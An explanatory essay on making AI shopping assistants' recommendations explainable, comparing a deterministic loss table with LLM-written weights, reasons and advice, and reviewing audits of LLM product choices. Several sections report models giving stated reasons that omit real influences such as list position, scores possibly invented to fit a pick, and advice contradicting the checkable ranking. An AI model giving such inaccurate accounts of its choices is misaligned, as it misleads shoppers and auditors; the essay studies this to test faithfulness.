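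A filter works like an infinite loss. If the record specifies MSI, a Lenovo is ruled out even if it costs half as much and has twice the storage. The legend also includes infinite values for the other four attributes, so a soft preference becomes a hard constraint when a product misses it by enough. Both laptops have finite totals, so if the published figures come from the same example, the cut-offs must lie beyond a 29% overspend and a 49% storage shortfall.

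An attribute without a loss has no effect on the total. Keyboard feel has no loss because it has no natural number. Battery life and weight do have numbers, but Cleo's record has no field for them, so the ranker can't favor light laptops for a shopper who wants one. In the usability paper, Schott and colleagues propose searching descriptions and reviews for such qualities and adding a limited adjustment after the filters. They would show the user a match score and the review passages it is based on. The order would still be deterministic, but the explanation would depend on how well the software interprets a review that calls the keyboard "a bit mushy".

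### Where the method comes from

Decision analysts have used sums like this for decades in multi-attribute utility theory, which covers choices between options that differ in several respects people care about. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) is the manuscript of a standard book on the subject. When the outcomes are certain, as with a laptop's listed specifications, analysts speak of a value function. In its additive form, each attribute gets a score between 0 for its worst level and 1 for its best, and an option's value is the weighted sum of these scores. Cleo's total uses losses instead of scores, so the option with the lowest total ranks first.

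The filters come from another tradition, constraint-based recommenders. *Knowledge-based recommender systems* (Uta, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) explains that in these systems, experts write explicit rules about which products are compatible with which requirements. The recommender removes products that break a rule and ranks the rest, for instance by adding up their scores on dimensions such as economy and quality, weighted by importance to the user. The paper also lists four ways to score an attribute: less is better, more is better, equal is better and nearer is better. Its example of "nearer is better" is the size of a television for a living room, and Cleo's screen loss works the same way. Cleo scores price differently from all four, since under "less is better" the £600 laptop would beat the £999 one outright.

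Older constraint-based systems often treated the budget as a filter too. *An Overview of Direct Diagnosis and Repair Techniques* (Felfernig, Reiterer and colleagues, 2021) describes a small recommender for personal computers that removes everything above the user's maximum price. Of the two MSI laptops, that rule would exclude A, and an equally strict rule for storage would exclude B. If the shop had no other MSI laptops of the right type, the shopper would get no results.

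Felfernig and colleagues handle empty results by identifying the conflicting requirements. In their example, a user wants a computer for scientific work with a particular processor and motherboard, but the rules allow neither component for scientific work. The software searches for the smallest sets of requirements whose removal would make a recommendation possible. It then presents two possible repairs to the user, who can either give up scientific work or change both components. Cleo mostly avoids empty results by penalizing laptops that miss a numeric requirement instead of excluding them. It can still have no laptops left to recommend when the brand and GPU filters conflict, and the Cleo paper describes no repair step for that case.

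### When a sum is a sound way to rank

A weighted sum can reproduce a person's preferences only if those preferences have a certain structure. Smith and Dyer (2021) state the classic result in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that a person's tradeoffs among any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, a buyer who would pay £200 for more storage in a laptop with a 17-inch screen should pay the same for it in one with a 14-inch screen.

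Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give a simple case in which independence fails. Many diners prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. A sum gives each wine a single score regardless of the dish, so whatever the weights, the wine with the higher score ranks first with both dishes.

A laptop buyer can have preferences of the same sort. She may be choosing between a large machine as her only computer and a small one for travel. She would pay £200 more for the extra storage on the large machine but not on the small one, because her files are at home. Cleo's sum applies the same exchange rate between storage and price at every screen size, so it will get one of these choices wrong.

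Bouyssou and Pirlot note that many specialists blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes. The diner's problem disappears if "wine suits the dish" is treated as its own attribute. Similarly, an advisor could first ask whether the laptop is for travel and then use a separate set of weights for each answer. That seems better than replacing the sum with a more complicated formula, which would be harder for a shopper or an auditor to check.

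Adding up scores for different attributes requires comparable scales as well as independence. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a person who values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length (and by a term for consumption, which stays fixed here). Her preferences are independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Suppose an analyst asks her for the halfway point between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1. She will naturally say 0.6. For an additive model, the analyst should instead ask what she would give up for each improvement. Starting from 50 years of life each time, she would sacrifice 40 of them to go from 0.2 to about 0.45, and 40 to go from 0.45 to 1, so the halfway point is about 0.45. An analyst who asks about each attribute separately and adds up the answers may rank her options incorrectly.

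A weakness of Cleo's losses is that half the required memory and half the required storage both give a loss of 0.5, although nobody has asked the shopper whether they are equally bad. For video editing, having 8 GB of memory instead of 16 GB could make the laptop frustrating to use every day, while too little storage may only mean carrying an external drive. The straight-line scale also gives a drop from 16 GB to 12 GB the same added loss as a drop from 8 GB to 4 GB.

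Decision analysts avoid this problem by asking about trade-offs directly. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a method called even swaps, using the example of a consultant comparing offices to rent. One office is larger with better services, and another is cheaper. The consultant says how much extra rent he would pay for more space and how much less he would expect to pay with fewer services. The analyst adjusts the rents accordingly until the offices differ in so few respects that one is plainly better.

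The same procedure works for the two laptops. Suppose the shopper would pay £150 for the 488 GB that laptop B lacks. Then B is as good to her as an imaginary version with 1 TB at £1,037. That is £254 less than laptop A, so she should buy B unless she values A's additional memory at more than £254. Storage alone would justify A only if she would pay more than £404, the difference in price, for the extra 488 GB. Cleo would learn more about the right order from one question of this kind than from the loss table, though a shopper who has never thought about storage may struggle to answer it.

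A shopper can also reveal her trade-offs by reacting to products. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) studies tools that show people example options and build a model of their preferences from their criticisms. A shopper who looks at laptop A and asks for something "cheaper, even if it has less storage" gives the system some information about her weights without stating them as numbers.

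### Letting the language model write the weights

Most people describe their priorities in words, so a language model could translate those words into weights. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. In LISTEN-U, one of the paper's two methods, the user describes in writing what they want, and the model assigns a weight to each numerical attribute. Some categories, such as whether headphones are wireless, are coded as numbers so that they can be weighted too. Ordinary code scales the attributes from 0 to 1, computes each product's weighted sum and finds the winner. The model then receives the winner's full description, including text that the sum ignores, and revises the weights. After a set number of rounds, the method returns the last weights and the product they select.

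The other method, LISTEN-T, has no weights and no formula to rerun. The model picks a favourite from each of several random batches of products and then chooses among the favourites. LISTEN-U is closer to Cleo because anyone with the final weights and the catalogue can recompute its choice.

Jovine and colleagues tried both methods on four problems with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and ran each combination 40 times. For each problem, one person with relevant experience wrote down their priorities and ranked the best 11 to 16 options by hand. The researchers checked where each method's pick placed in that person's ranking.

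They also measured how well a weighted sum could suit each problem. They generated 10,000 random sets of weights and calculated concordance, the share of sets for which the top option was on the person's list.

| Problem | Options | Options ranked by the person | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam timetable | 4,938 | 11 | 0.0015 |
| Flight from Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.0025 |
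| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 0.055 |
| Flight from Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 0.336 |

Both methods tended to do better than the automatic alternatives, which included an equally weighted average and asking the model to rank everything at once. LISTEN-U did best where concordance was high, while LISTEN-T was more reliable across the four problems. The exam timetable shows why weights can work poorly. Its instructions set strict tiers, in which reducing the number of students with five exams in a row comes before any general improvement in the schedule. In a weighted sum, enough small improvements can outweigh a serious problem unless the weights differ enormously.

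Concordance is only a rough guide because it also depends on how many options are on the list. The 15 ranked headphones make up almost a fifth of their catalogue, so a random pick would often be one of them. A random pick would rarely be one of the 11 timetables, which make up about 0.2% of their catalogue.

The headphones provide the most direct comparison with Cleo. The original instructions contained strict requirements, such as active noise cancellation and at least 30 hours of battery life. When Jovine and colleagues replaced these with softer preferences, concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244 and LISTEN-U improved significantly. LISTEN-T performed well on both versions. The researchers conclude that a weighted sum handles thresholds poorly. But the softer version also describes a student with different tastes, who doesn't care about price and likes heavier headphones, so the strict requirements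 may not account for the whole change. The result still supports Cleo's decision to apply filters before adding anything up.

Jovine and colleagues tested whether the weights reflect the user's own words by removing the user's description and leaving only a role for the model and definitions of the attributes. Llama's choices generally became worse, but there was no clear difference for Gemini in most cases. Gemini's weights may have come largely from general ideas about what makes good headphones or a good flight, and a user could not tell this by looking at them.

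People also found the descriptions hard to interpret. Four volunteers read the same instructions and searched the same options with filters and sorting tools. Their best picks were very good, but many of their first choices weren't on the original person's list. Four people are too few for a reliable comparison, but a paragraph about someone's priorities may well fit several sets of weights.

The two systems also scale attributes differently. Cleo measures price against the shopper's budget, so adding a laptop to the catalogue doesn't change the losses of the others. LISTEN-U scales each attribute across the whole catalogue. If headphones cost between $20 and $520, a $100 difference takes up a fifth of the price scale. Adding one pair at $5,020 reduces that to a fiftieth. With unchanged weights, price differences among the original headphones would then count a tenth as much, and a different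 pair could rank first even though the shopper's wishes were the same.

Cleo could adopt the weights and keep its own filters and budget-based losses. A shopper who says she stores her videos on an external drive might then get a storage weight of 0.5, which would put laptop B first. The model would be inferring that number, as with 32 GB for casual gaming, so the restatement would need to include it in a form she could correct, such as "I've counted storage half as much as price."

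## Which decisions the loss table explains and which stay with the language model

Whatever weights Cleo uses, its loss table has an advantage over most explanations of a recommendation because the same calculation fills the table and ranks the laptops. The argument that this makes the table faithful has three premises.

1. Only the ranker orders the products.
2. The explanation runs the same computation as the ranker.
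3. The explanation uses the same inputs as the ranker.

If all three premises are true, the table gives the true reason for the order. A laptop with a total loss of 0.58 ranks above one with 0.97 because its loss is lower, and nothing else can affect their order. This argument is based on how the software is built, so it doesn't need a user study, but any of the premises could be false.

### Testing the premises

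Cleo's architecture makes it hard for anything except the ranker to affect the order of the laptops. A coordinating module calls the language model and the ranker in turn, and neither can change the other's code or output. However, the loss table leaves out the customer ratings and prices that break ties, so if five laptops meet every requirement, it shows only five identical rows of zeros.

The second premise rests on Schott and colleagues' description of their own software. Even if that description is accurate, a shopper who sees exactly the numbers the ranker used could still misread them, because the printed losses are about twice what the legend implies.

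The third premise could fail if a user changes a requirement after receiving a list. Cleo keeps earlier lists in the chat so that users can return to them. Suppose a shopper asks for 1 TB of storage, receives a list, and then lowers the requirement to 512 GB. She scrolls back and asks why the old list ranked the £887 laptop second. If Cleo calculates the answer from the current record, the table will show no storage loss for that laptop, even though a storage loss put it second. The Cleo paper doesn't specify which record the explanation uses. Saving a copy of the record with each list would let Cleo explain the list using the requirements that produced it.

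The published table also leaves out the requirements, so a memory loss of zero looks the same whether the record specifies 8 GB or 16 GB. The ranker takes each laptop's specifications from the catalogue. If a listing gives the wrong amount of memory, the table will accurately explain a ranking based on that error.

These problems are fairly small, and a developer could fix most of them in an afternoon. The larger limitation is that the conclusion covers very little.

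### Laptops that never reach the table

In Cleo's later interface, the shopper selects up to three laptops from the list and opens the explanation for them. She can't select a laptop that a filter has removed, because it isn't on the list.

This hides some of the language model's most important decisions, such as the dedicated-GPU filter it adds for casual gaming. Each laptop that passes gets a tick and the words "Meets all filters". The tick is correct, but it doesn't show the shopper that the model's interpretation excluded a cheaper laptop that might have suited her.

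Cleo could show the effect by running the ranker again without the filter, and might then report, "Without the dedicated GPU, the best match would cost £540." Because the ranker is deterministic, any difference between the two lists would come from the changed requirement. The same method would work for an inferred storage requirement. Schott and colleagues plan to add "counterfactual steering controls" but don't describe them, and this would be a useful one to build.

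Nor can the table justify the formula's exchange rate between storage and money, which the developers chose.

### When the written advice disagrees with the ranking

Cleo's language model also gives its own advice. A shopper can select two or three laptops and click "Compare selected with AI". Fixed rules first compare the laptops' specifications with each other and with the requirements record. The model then turns the results into bullet points and adds a short personal recommendation based on the trade-off between price and performance.

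The Cleo paper prints one of these comparisons, for the two MSI laptops from the worked example. The comparison recommends the £887 laptop as "the best fit for your budget and needs" and suggests external storage for larger video projects. It also says the £1,291 laptop would be significantly better if the shopper can stretch her budget. But the paper's loss table ranks the £1,291 laptop first, with a total loss of 0.58 against 0.97 for the £887 laptop.

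This conflict exists only if the two screenshots show the same pair of laptops. The table doesn't list prices, but both rows are named "MSI 17.3 inches Display", as in the comparison. One laptop in the table misses only the price requirement and the other misses only the storage requirement, which is also consistent with their being the same pair.

Neither answer is clearly wrong. The formula trades money against storage at a fixed rate, while the model's answer cites a "price-performance ratio" that the paper doesn't define. The model's answer also includes the option of an external drive, which the formula can't represent, and a good salesperson might well give the same advice. But a shopper who follows it will buy the laptop that the checkable ranking put second. The model can't change that ranking, and no table shows how it arrived at its advice.

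One example doesn't show how often this happens, and Schott and colleagues don't report a rate. A researcher could easily measure it by generating comparisons for several hundred pairs of laptops and counting how often the model recommends the one with the higher total loss. Repeating each comparison with the laptops in both orders would show whether the recommendation is stable.

The bullet points have smaller problems. They describe the £1,291 laptop's 1 TB of storage as exceeding a 1 TB requirement, which it only meets. They also call the memory and storage figures "requested". The record doesn't show where a value came from, so the model can't reliably avoid that word for a figure Cleo inferred.

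Cleo's highlights, which are short descriptions of single products, can give shoppers reasons to like a product that don't explain its rank. In the paper's example, a highlight praises a Lenovo laptop for having more memory and storage than the user requested. Under the formula, extra memory doesn't reduce the loss, so it can't have improved the laptop's rank.

Schott and colleagues later changed the comparison window. In their usability paper, it contains a specification table, a summary of specifications and recent customer reviews, and a web search for reviews. The text of those reviews does not affect the losses. Three of the seven participants opened this window when they were looking for "Why this ranking?", so shoppers may mistake the comparison for the ranking explanation. The ranking explanation now opens with a chart and a written account of how well each laptop matches, and shows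 the exact penalties only after another click.

Removing the model's recommendation would also remove sensible suggestions such as the external drive. It seems better to have code compare the model's choice with the ranking and point out any disagreement: "The ranking puts the £1,291 laptop first. The assistant suggests the £887 one because you could add an external drive." The shopper would still have to trust the model's reason, but she would know that its advice differs from the ranking.

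### Where the 32 GB comes from

The restatement leaves less unexplained. If Cleo tells a shopper that it has set 32 GB of memory for casual gaming, she learns which value it chose but not why. The model may have learned from its training data that games need a lot of memory, or it may be copying a number that a developer wrote in Cleo's extraction prompt, which includes casual gaming as an example.

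An experiment could separate these explanations. The researcher would prepare three versions of the prompt that differ only in the example: the original, one in which the example says 24 GB, and one without the example. She would send "I want a laptop for casual gaming" perhaps 50 times with each version and record the model's output before the clean-up code changes it. The table gives the results expected under each explanation.

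| Version of the prompt | If the model copies the example | If the model relies on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Example says 32 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Example says 24 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| No example | Another value, or none | 32 GB |

The first row shows why watching Cleo in normal use can't answer the question. 24 GB is useful because the model is unlikely to choose it unprompted. Real results might be mixed. For instance, if the model usually chose 16 GB without the example but sometimes chose 32 GB, that would suggest the example strengthens an existing tendency.

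Two more messages would show how far the example's influence extends. "I play the odd game at weekends" has a similar meaning in different words. "I need a laptop for spreadsheets" should be unaffected. If its memory value also fell when the example changed to 24 GB, the example would be influencing what the model treats as a normal amount of memory.

For the exact phrase "casual gaming", copying seems the more likely explanation, since developers include examples in a prompt so that the model will follow them. In that case the 32 GB is a developer's decision, and changing it means editing one line of the prompt. Asking the model why it chose 32 GB wouldn't show whether it had copied the number, because it could give a plausible answer about modern games either way.

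### Two assistants with the same restatement

A restatement of the shopper's needs can also be accurate without having affected the ranking. Imagine two shops, Harbour and Mill. Harbour's assistant stores the shopper's needs in a record, ranks the laptops with a formula, and writes the restatement from the record. Mill's assistant has a language model choose laptops directly from the chat, then makes a separate request for a summary of what the shopper wants.

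Both assistants rank the £1,291 laptop first and print the same sentence: "You want an MSI laptop with a 17-inch screen, a dedicated GPU and 1 TB of storage for about £1,000." A shopper can't tell from the screen that only Harbour used these requirements to rank the products.

An auditor may not be able to tell the two systems apart by chatting with them. If she writes that 512 GB is enough, Harbour updates its record and moves the £887 laptop to the top. Mill's model also reads the message and may well do the same. She has to edit the stored needs without changing the chat. Changing 1 TB to 512 GB in Harbour's record changes the order, but the same edit to Mill's summary has no effect because no part of the system reads it.

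Mill's restatement still lets the shopper correct a misunderstanding, but it isn't evidence of why the £1,291 laptop came first.

Cleo's ranked list works like Harbour's. Cleo's written recommendation is harder to classify, because the fixed rules supply comparisons based on the record but the model decides how much each comparison matters. Changing the record and regenerating the recommendation many times would show how closely the recommendation follows the record.

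### Turning a trained model's calculation into sentences

Recommenders that learn from past ratings do calculations too large to print as a table, so an explanation has to select or simplify. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) criticises a common way of doing this, which is to train a language model to imitate customer reviews. The resulting explanations can be fluent but useless, such as "i 'm not a big fan of the store", which one system produced for a restaurant.

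Their own system, FIRE, predicts whether a user will like, dislike or feel neutral about an item. It works in four steps.

1. A language model reads past reviews and extracts users' needs and items' features, such as a wish for quiet or an attentive concierge. Software groups similar phrases.
2. For each user and item, FIRE counts how often each group appears and adds up the accompanying ratings. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, makes the prediction from these numbers.
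3. A method called SHAP divides the prediction into a contribution from each input, based on how much that input changes the result in combination with others.
4. A language model receives the names of the most influential inputs and the predicted sentiment, and writes an explanation of 20–30 words.

The explanation is therefore tied to the predictor through the SHAP scores, a looser connection than Cleo's. The final predictors used at least 1,000 trees. A sentence naming five features can be a useful summary, but a reader can't recalculate the prediction from it the way she can add up Cleo's four losses.

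The last step may lose more information. FIRE selects inputs by the size of their contribution, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the prediction, and Sani and colleagues don't mention giving the language model the direction. If a hotel's poor record on cleanliness counted against it but the overall prediction was still positive, the model might praise the hotel's cleanliness. The prompt also asks the model to connect a user's need with a feature of the item, but SHAP scores each input separately, so the model may have to invent the connection. One explanation in the paper matches an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms to the guest's expectations for "convenient dining".

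FIRE predicts about as well as more complicated systems. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants. The best competing systems scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63. So on these datasets, using inputs with readable names reduced accuracy little or not at all.

The evidence that the explanations are faithful is weaker. Sani and colleagues measured how often an explanation mentioned the same need or feature as the user's own review. FIRE matched the user's need in 50–57% of cases and the item's feature in 24–50%, usually more often than the other systems. But this test compares the explanation with the user's opinion, not with the predictor's calculation. If the prediction was based on a hotel's staff and the user wrote about the pool, a faithful explanation would fail the test. A more direct test would alter the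 inputs named in the explanation and check whether the prediction changed.

### Limiting what the language model may mention

Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026), in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, take their evidence from inside the predictor. Their system, MG-GAT, uses past ratings, business attributes (such as outdoor seating), friendships between users, and links between similar or nearby businesses to predict how many stars a Yelp user will give a business.

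To build its description of a restaurant, MG-GAT combines information from linked restaurants, or neighbours. It gives each neighbour a weight, and the weights add up to 1. They depend on a score that is a simple sum over attributes. For two neighbours *k* and *k′* of the same restaurant,

score(k) − score(k′) = w · (x_k − x_k′),

where *x* lists a neighbour's attributes and *w* contains the learned importance of each one. If the neighbours differ only in outdoor seating, the weight on outdoor seating accounts for the whole difference in their scores. This is as exact as Cleo's table, but it explains only why one neighbour counted for more than another. MG-GAT then passes the combined information through further layers, adds other learned values and calculates the rating. The attribute scores don't break down that final number.

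A language model turns part of this evidence into a paragraph. It receives only the most important attributes and the most influential neighbours that the user has rated highly. It must list the evidence it uses, and software rejects any draft that lists anything the model did not receive. If the software checks only this list, it will miss any attribute that the paragraph mentions but the list omits.

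The evidence is also incomplete. According to the online appendix to the published version, *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, the explanation stage doesn't receive the signals from the user's side of the network. A user's friends may therefore affect the predicted rating without appearing in the explanation.

The restrictions reduced factual errors. Leng and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations for 102 Ontario restaurants, and three people checked them against the information in the prompt. With ordinary prompting, 24.24% of the explanations contained an unsupported or contradictory statement, such as attributing one restaurant's outdoor seating to another. With the full procedure, 9.8% did. This shows that the explanations described the restaurants more accurately, but not that they described the prediction accurately.

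From the drafts that pass the check, the system chooses the one that a language model scores best on qualities such as trust and persuasiveness. Leng and colleagues weighted each quality by how well it predicted people's engagement in a pilot study. The evidence limits what the explanation may mention, but the system favours wording that is likely to interest the customer. One explanation ends with "give Fanzone Wings & Ribs a try!"

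An experiment with 1,363 participants shows how poorly people can judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Participants imagined a recommendation for their closest friend and saw either no explanation or one of four kinds. MG-GAT produced all the recommendations, but one group's explanation came from SHAP scores for a different model, which the researchers had trained on restaurant attributes alone.

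| Rating out of 7 | MG-GAT explanation | SHAP explanation of another predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the friend understand the basis of the recommendation | 5.83 | 5.64 |
| Increases confidence in the system | 5.35 | 4.73 |
| Persuades the friend to visit | 5.23 | 4.55 |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but the differences in the other two rows were. Participants found the MG-GAT explanations more convincing, but it isn't clear that they felt they understood the recommendation better. The two explanations also differed in wording and in the attributes they mentioned, so the higher trust may not come from the closer connection to the predictor.

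Leng and colleagues also measured how much accuracy MG-GAT loses by keeping its attribute scores readable. In Ontario, its typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.210 stars with readable scores and 1.130 with extra layers that made the scores unreadable. In Pennsylvania, the figures were 1.249 and 1.217. They consider this loss modest, which is reasonable for restaurant recommendations, although the readable version's error in Ontario was also slightly higher than the 1.203 of an existing system.

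Neither system was compared with a fixed formula like Cleo's, so these results don't show how much accuracy a laptop shop would gain by switching. Both systems are more flexible, because they learn how much each factor matters instead of relying on a developer's choice. FIRE can also learn from reviews that a guest cares about polite staff, which Cleo's record would have no field for. But both systems need a history to learn from. FIRE's data included only users and items with at least 20 interactions, whereas many people buy a laptop once every few years.

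A laptop shop could gain some of this flexibility and keep an exact table by learning the weights in Cleo's sum from many customers' past choices, without changing the form of the sum. The weighted entries in the table would still add up to the total that determined the rank.

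## When the language model ranks by itself: stated reasons and measured influences

An assistant that leaves the ranking to a language model has no loss table to print, but it can produce something that looks like one. Asked to score three laptops, it may give each one scores such as "price 8/10, memory 9/10, storage 6/10", with totals that put the laptop it recommends first. Cleo's software sorts products by the numbers it computes, but a language model writes its scores as text, like the rest of the reply, and nothing makes the ranking follow from them. The model may pick a laptop and then produce scores that fit the pick.

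Scores written before the choice could affect it, because a model's earlier text is part of its input as it continues. An experimenter could test whether they do by changing a 6 to a 9 and letting the model continue from there. If the choice never changes, the scores did not affect it.

The same doubt applies to reasons in ordinary prose. A stated reason is the model's written explanation for its choice. It needs to be compared with measured influence, which is how much the model's choices change when an experimenter varies an attribute.

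### Varying the attributes at random

An attribute's influence is hard to measure from real listings because attributes tend to be correlated. If highly rated hotels also charge more and have more reviews, an assistant's picks can't show which of the three influenced them. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing the products and drawing each attribute's value at random.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) gave a model a traveller's request and five invented hotels in each trial, all with four stars and near the city centre. The model named one hotel and gave a reason in one or two sentences. The researchers randomized the order of the hotels and seven attributes: guest rating, number of reviews, date of the latest review, price, whether the hotel belonged to a chain, whether its management replied to reviews, and whether it had a Green Key environmental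 certificate.

The influence of a top rating is then a difference between two averages:

influence = P(recommended, given 4.7 stars) − P(recommended, given 3.9 stars)

Each probability is an average over all the random combinations of the other attributes. Because ratings were assigned at random, the hotels with 4.7 stars were on average no cheaper and no higher on the list than the rest, so the difference in probability must come from the rating. Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect.

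The main experiment ran 3,024 trials on each of twelve models, spread over three kinds of traveller and nine wordings of the request. Four were open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B, Phi-3 mini and Mixtral 8x7B. The others were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Several of these are no longer current, and the pooled results give them the same weight as the newest.

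### What moved the hotel recommendations

| Change to a hotel | Change in its chance of recommendation | Equivalent in price per night |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points | $126 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points | |
| Green Key certificate | +11.6 points | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points | $33 |
| First on the list instead of an average later place | +2.9 points | $12 |
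| Chain instead of independent | −1.8 points | −$7 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 points | $6 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points | $0.50 |

A random pick among five hotels would give each a 20% chance. The effects imply that the models recommended a 3.9-star hotel about 6% of the time and a 4.7-star hotel about 38% of the time.

The last column uses price as a common unit. A hotel lost 30.0 points when its price rose by $120 a night, or a quarter of a point per dollar. Being first added 2.9 points, as much as a price cut of about $12 a night. This assumes that every dollar counts equally, but the first $60 increase lowered the result by 21.4 points and the second by only 8.7. First place is worth about $8 at the rate for cheaper hotels and about $20 at the rate for expensive ones.

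The $12 is also an average over very different models. Order made almost no difference for most of them, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. That result alone adds about two points to the pooled figure for the twelve models. A hotel owner would learn more from the result for the model her guests use.

A model can add a preference that the user never expressed, such as one for an environmental certificate. One of the three travellers was a family watching its budget, whose request didn't mention the environment. The certificate was still worth $37 a night in recommendations to that family, compared with $65 for a couple who said that sustainability mattered to them. An assistant could restate the family's needs perfectly without mentioning this preference. The strength of the preference ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points across models.

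Baig and Ali work for Fandaqah, a hospitality company that also paid for the computing. The paper discloses this and offers the data on request. The experiment covers only the choice among five given hotels, so it can't show which hotels an assistant would have found on its own.

### Where the stated reasons differ

Baig and colleagues then used a keyword search to count how often each attribute appeared in 35,223 of the models' reasons. They compared these counts with each attribute's share of the total measured influence. For every model, the order of attributes by count partly matched their order by influence, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation).

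These correlations are less reassuring than they seem, because rating and price dominate and almost any sensible reason mentions them. If a model's reasons put all eight factors in the right order, except that brand moved up from sixth place to third and list position dropped from fifth to last, the rank correlation would still be 0.74. That is above the audit's median of about 0.69.

The audit found errors of this kind. List position accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence but appeared in at most 0.7% of any model's reasons. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4% and rarely appeared in the reasons. Brand accounted for only 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons.

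The result for list position is the most convincing of the three. A hotel's position on the list is unrelated to its quality, so a traveller would want to know that it had influenced the model, but the reasons almost never mention it. The evidence against the brand reasons is weaker because the 55% comes from one model, which may have given brand more weight than the others did, while the 2.0% is the average for all twelve. Averages can also hide influence that varies with the traveller. Being part of a chain counted against a hotel by the equivalent of $16.50 a night for the environmentally minded couple, but had no measurable effect for the business traveller.

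An average also can't show that a particular reason is wrong. If two hotels are otherwise equal, brand may decide between them even though it rarely matters overall. To check one recommendation, an experimenter could change the attribute given as the reason and ask again. For example, if a model recommends the Hotel Marlowe "because it belongs to a major chain", the experimenter could describe the Marlowe as independent and rerun the request. If the model still picks it, the reason looks doubtful, although the Marlowe may have been far enough ahead to win without the chain. A fairer test would also change an attribute that wasn't given as a reason and compare how often each change alters the pick.

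Asking for the reason before the choice shifted the measured influences by at most 0.8 points, so a shop can't expect its assistant to weigh hotels differently just because it gives its reason first.

### Putting a price on a seller's sentence

Any seller, such as a hotel, can add a flattering sentence to its listing more easily than it can quickly improve its ratings. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much such sentences are worth to the seller when a language model chooses the product.

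The obvious test shows the model two equivalent products at the same price, adds a sentence to one of them and counts how often the model picks it. This works poorly for strong sentences. If the model picks the product every time with either of two sentences, the test can't tell which sentence is stronger. Buecheler and colleagues therefore raised the price of the product with the sentence in steps, from 0 to 26% above its rival's. The price-equivalent of the sentence is the smallest premium at which the model picks the product no more than half the time:

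PE = the smallest *g* for which S(*g*) ≤ ½

Here S(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product at premium *g*. The researchers estimate the crossing point by drawing a straight line between the two nearest price steps. Each product carried the sentence in half of the trials and came first in half, so that a tendency to pick the first option would not be mistaken for a preference.

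GPT-4o, the main model in the audit, usually picked headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" even when they cost 12% more, but usually didn't when they cost 18% more. Its usual choice changed at an estimated premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. The table compares this premium with those for other sentences, for the same model and product type.

| Sentence in the listing | Picked at equal price | Price-equivalent |
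|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| A note about a printed serial number | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | At least 95% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the first four rows look about equally strong, and even the serial number wins nearly every time. But measured in money, the strongest of the four is worth 13 times as much as the weakest. The last row reverses the order found at equal prices. Its two listings report the same fact, and GPT-4o picked the positive version less often than it picked the product with few left in stock. When it did favour the positive version, though, it kept doing so at much higher prices.

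The full audit had 113,472 trials with seven models and two types of product. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, Amazon's Nova Micro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option about 97% of the time, so it had no measurable price-equivalents.

The other models are hard to compare because a price-equivalent rises both when the sentence attracts the model more and when the model cares less about price. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o and 1.6% to Claude Sonnet. Both were drawn to it at equal prices, but Claude Sonnet reacted more sharply once the recommended product cost more. At the other extreme, Nova Micro picked the more expensive of two equivalent products 44% of the time when the difference was 10% and neither listing had an added sentence. With the strongest best-seller claims, it kept picking the product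 at more than twice the price, which reflects its indifference to price more than the effect of the claims.

The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, so Buecheler and colleagues recommend relying on rough sizes and rankings. The 12.9% for the best-seller claim combines estimates for six pairs of headphones, which range from 10.0% to more than 26%. Rewording the task also moved the figures for strong sentences by up to about 8 points.

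Some of this influence may be reasonable. If 100,000 people really bought the headphones, that is weak evidence that they are good, and a human adviser might consider it too. GPT-4o also took some account of relevance. A recommendation by coffee experts was worth 21.6% on a coffee machine, while one by audio experts was worth 1.9%. But the shopper would presumably like to know that a sentence nobody had checked could outweigh a fifth of the price. These trials asked only for the word "Left" or "Right", so they don't show whether a model would have mentioned the sentence in its reasons. (A formula that reads only specifications and price, like Cleo's total loss, gives such a sentence no weight.)

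### Influence depends on the alternatives

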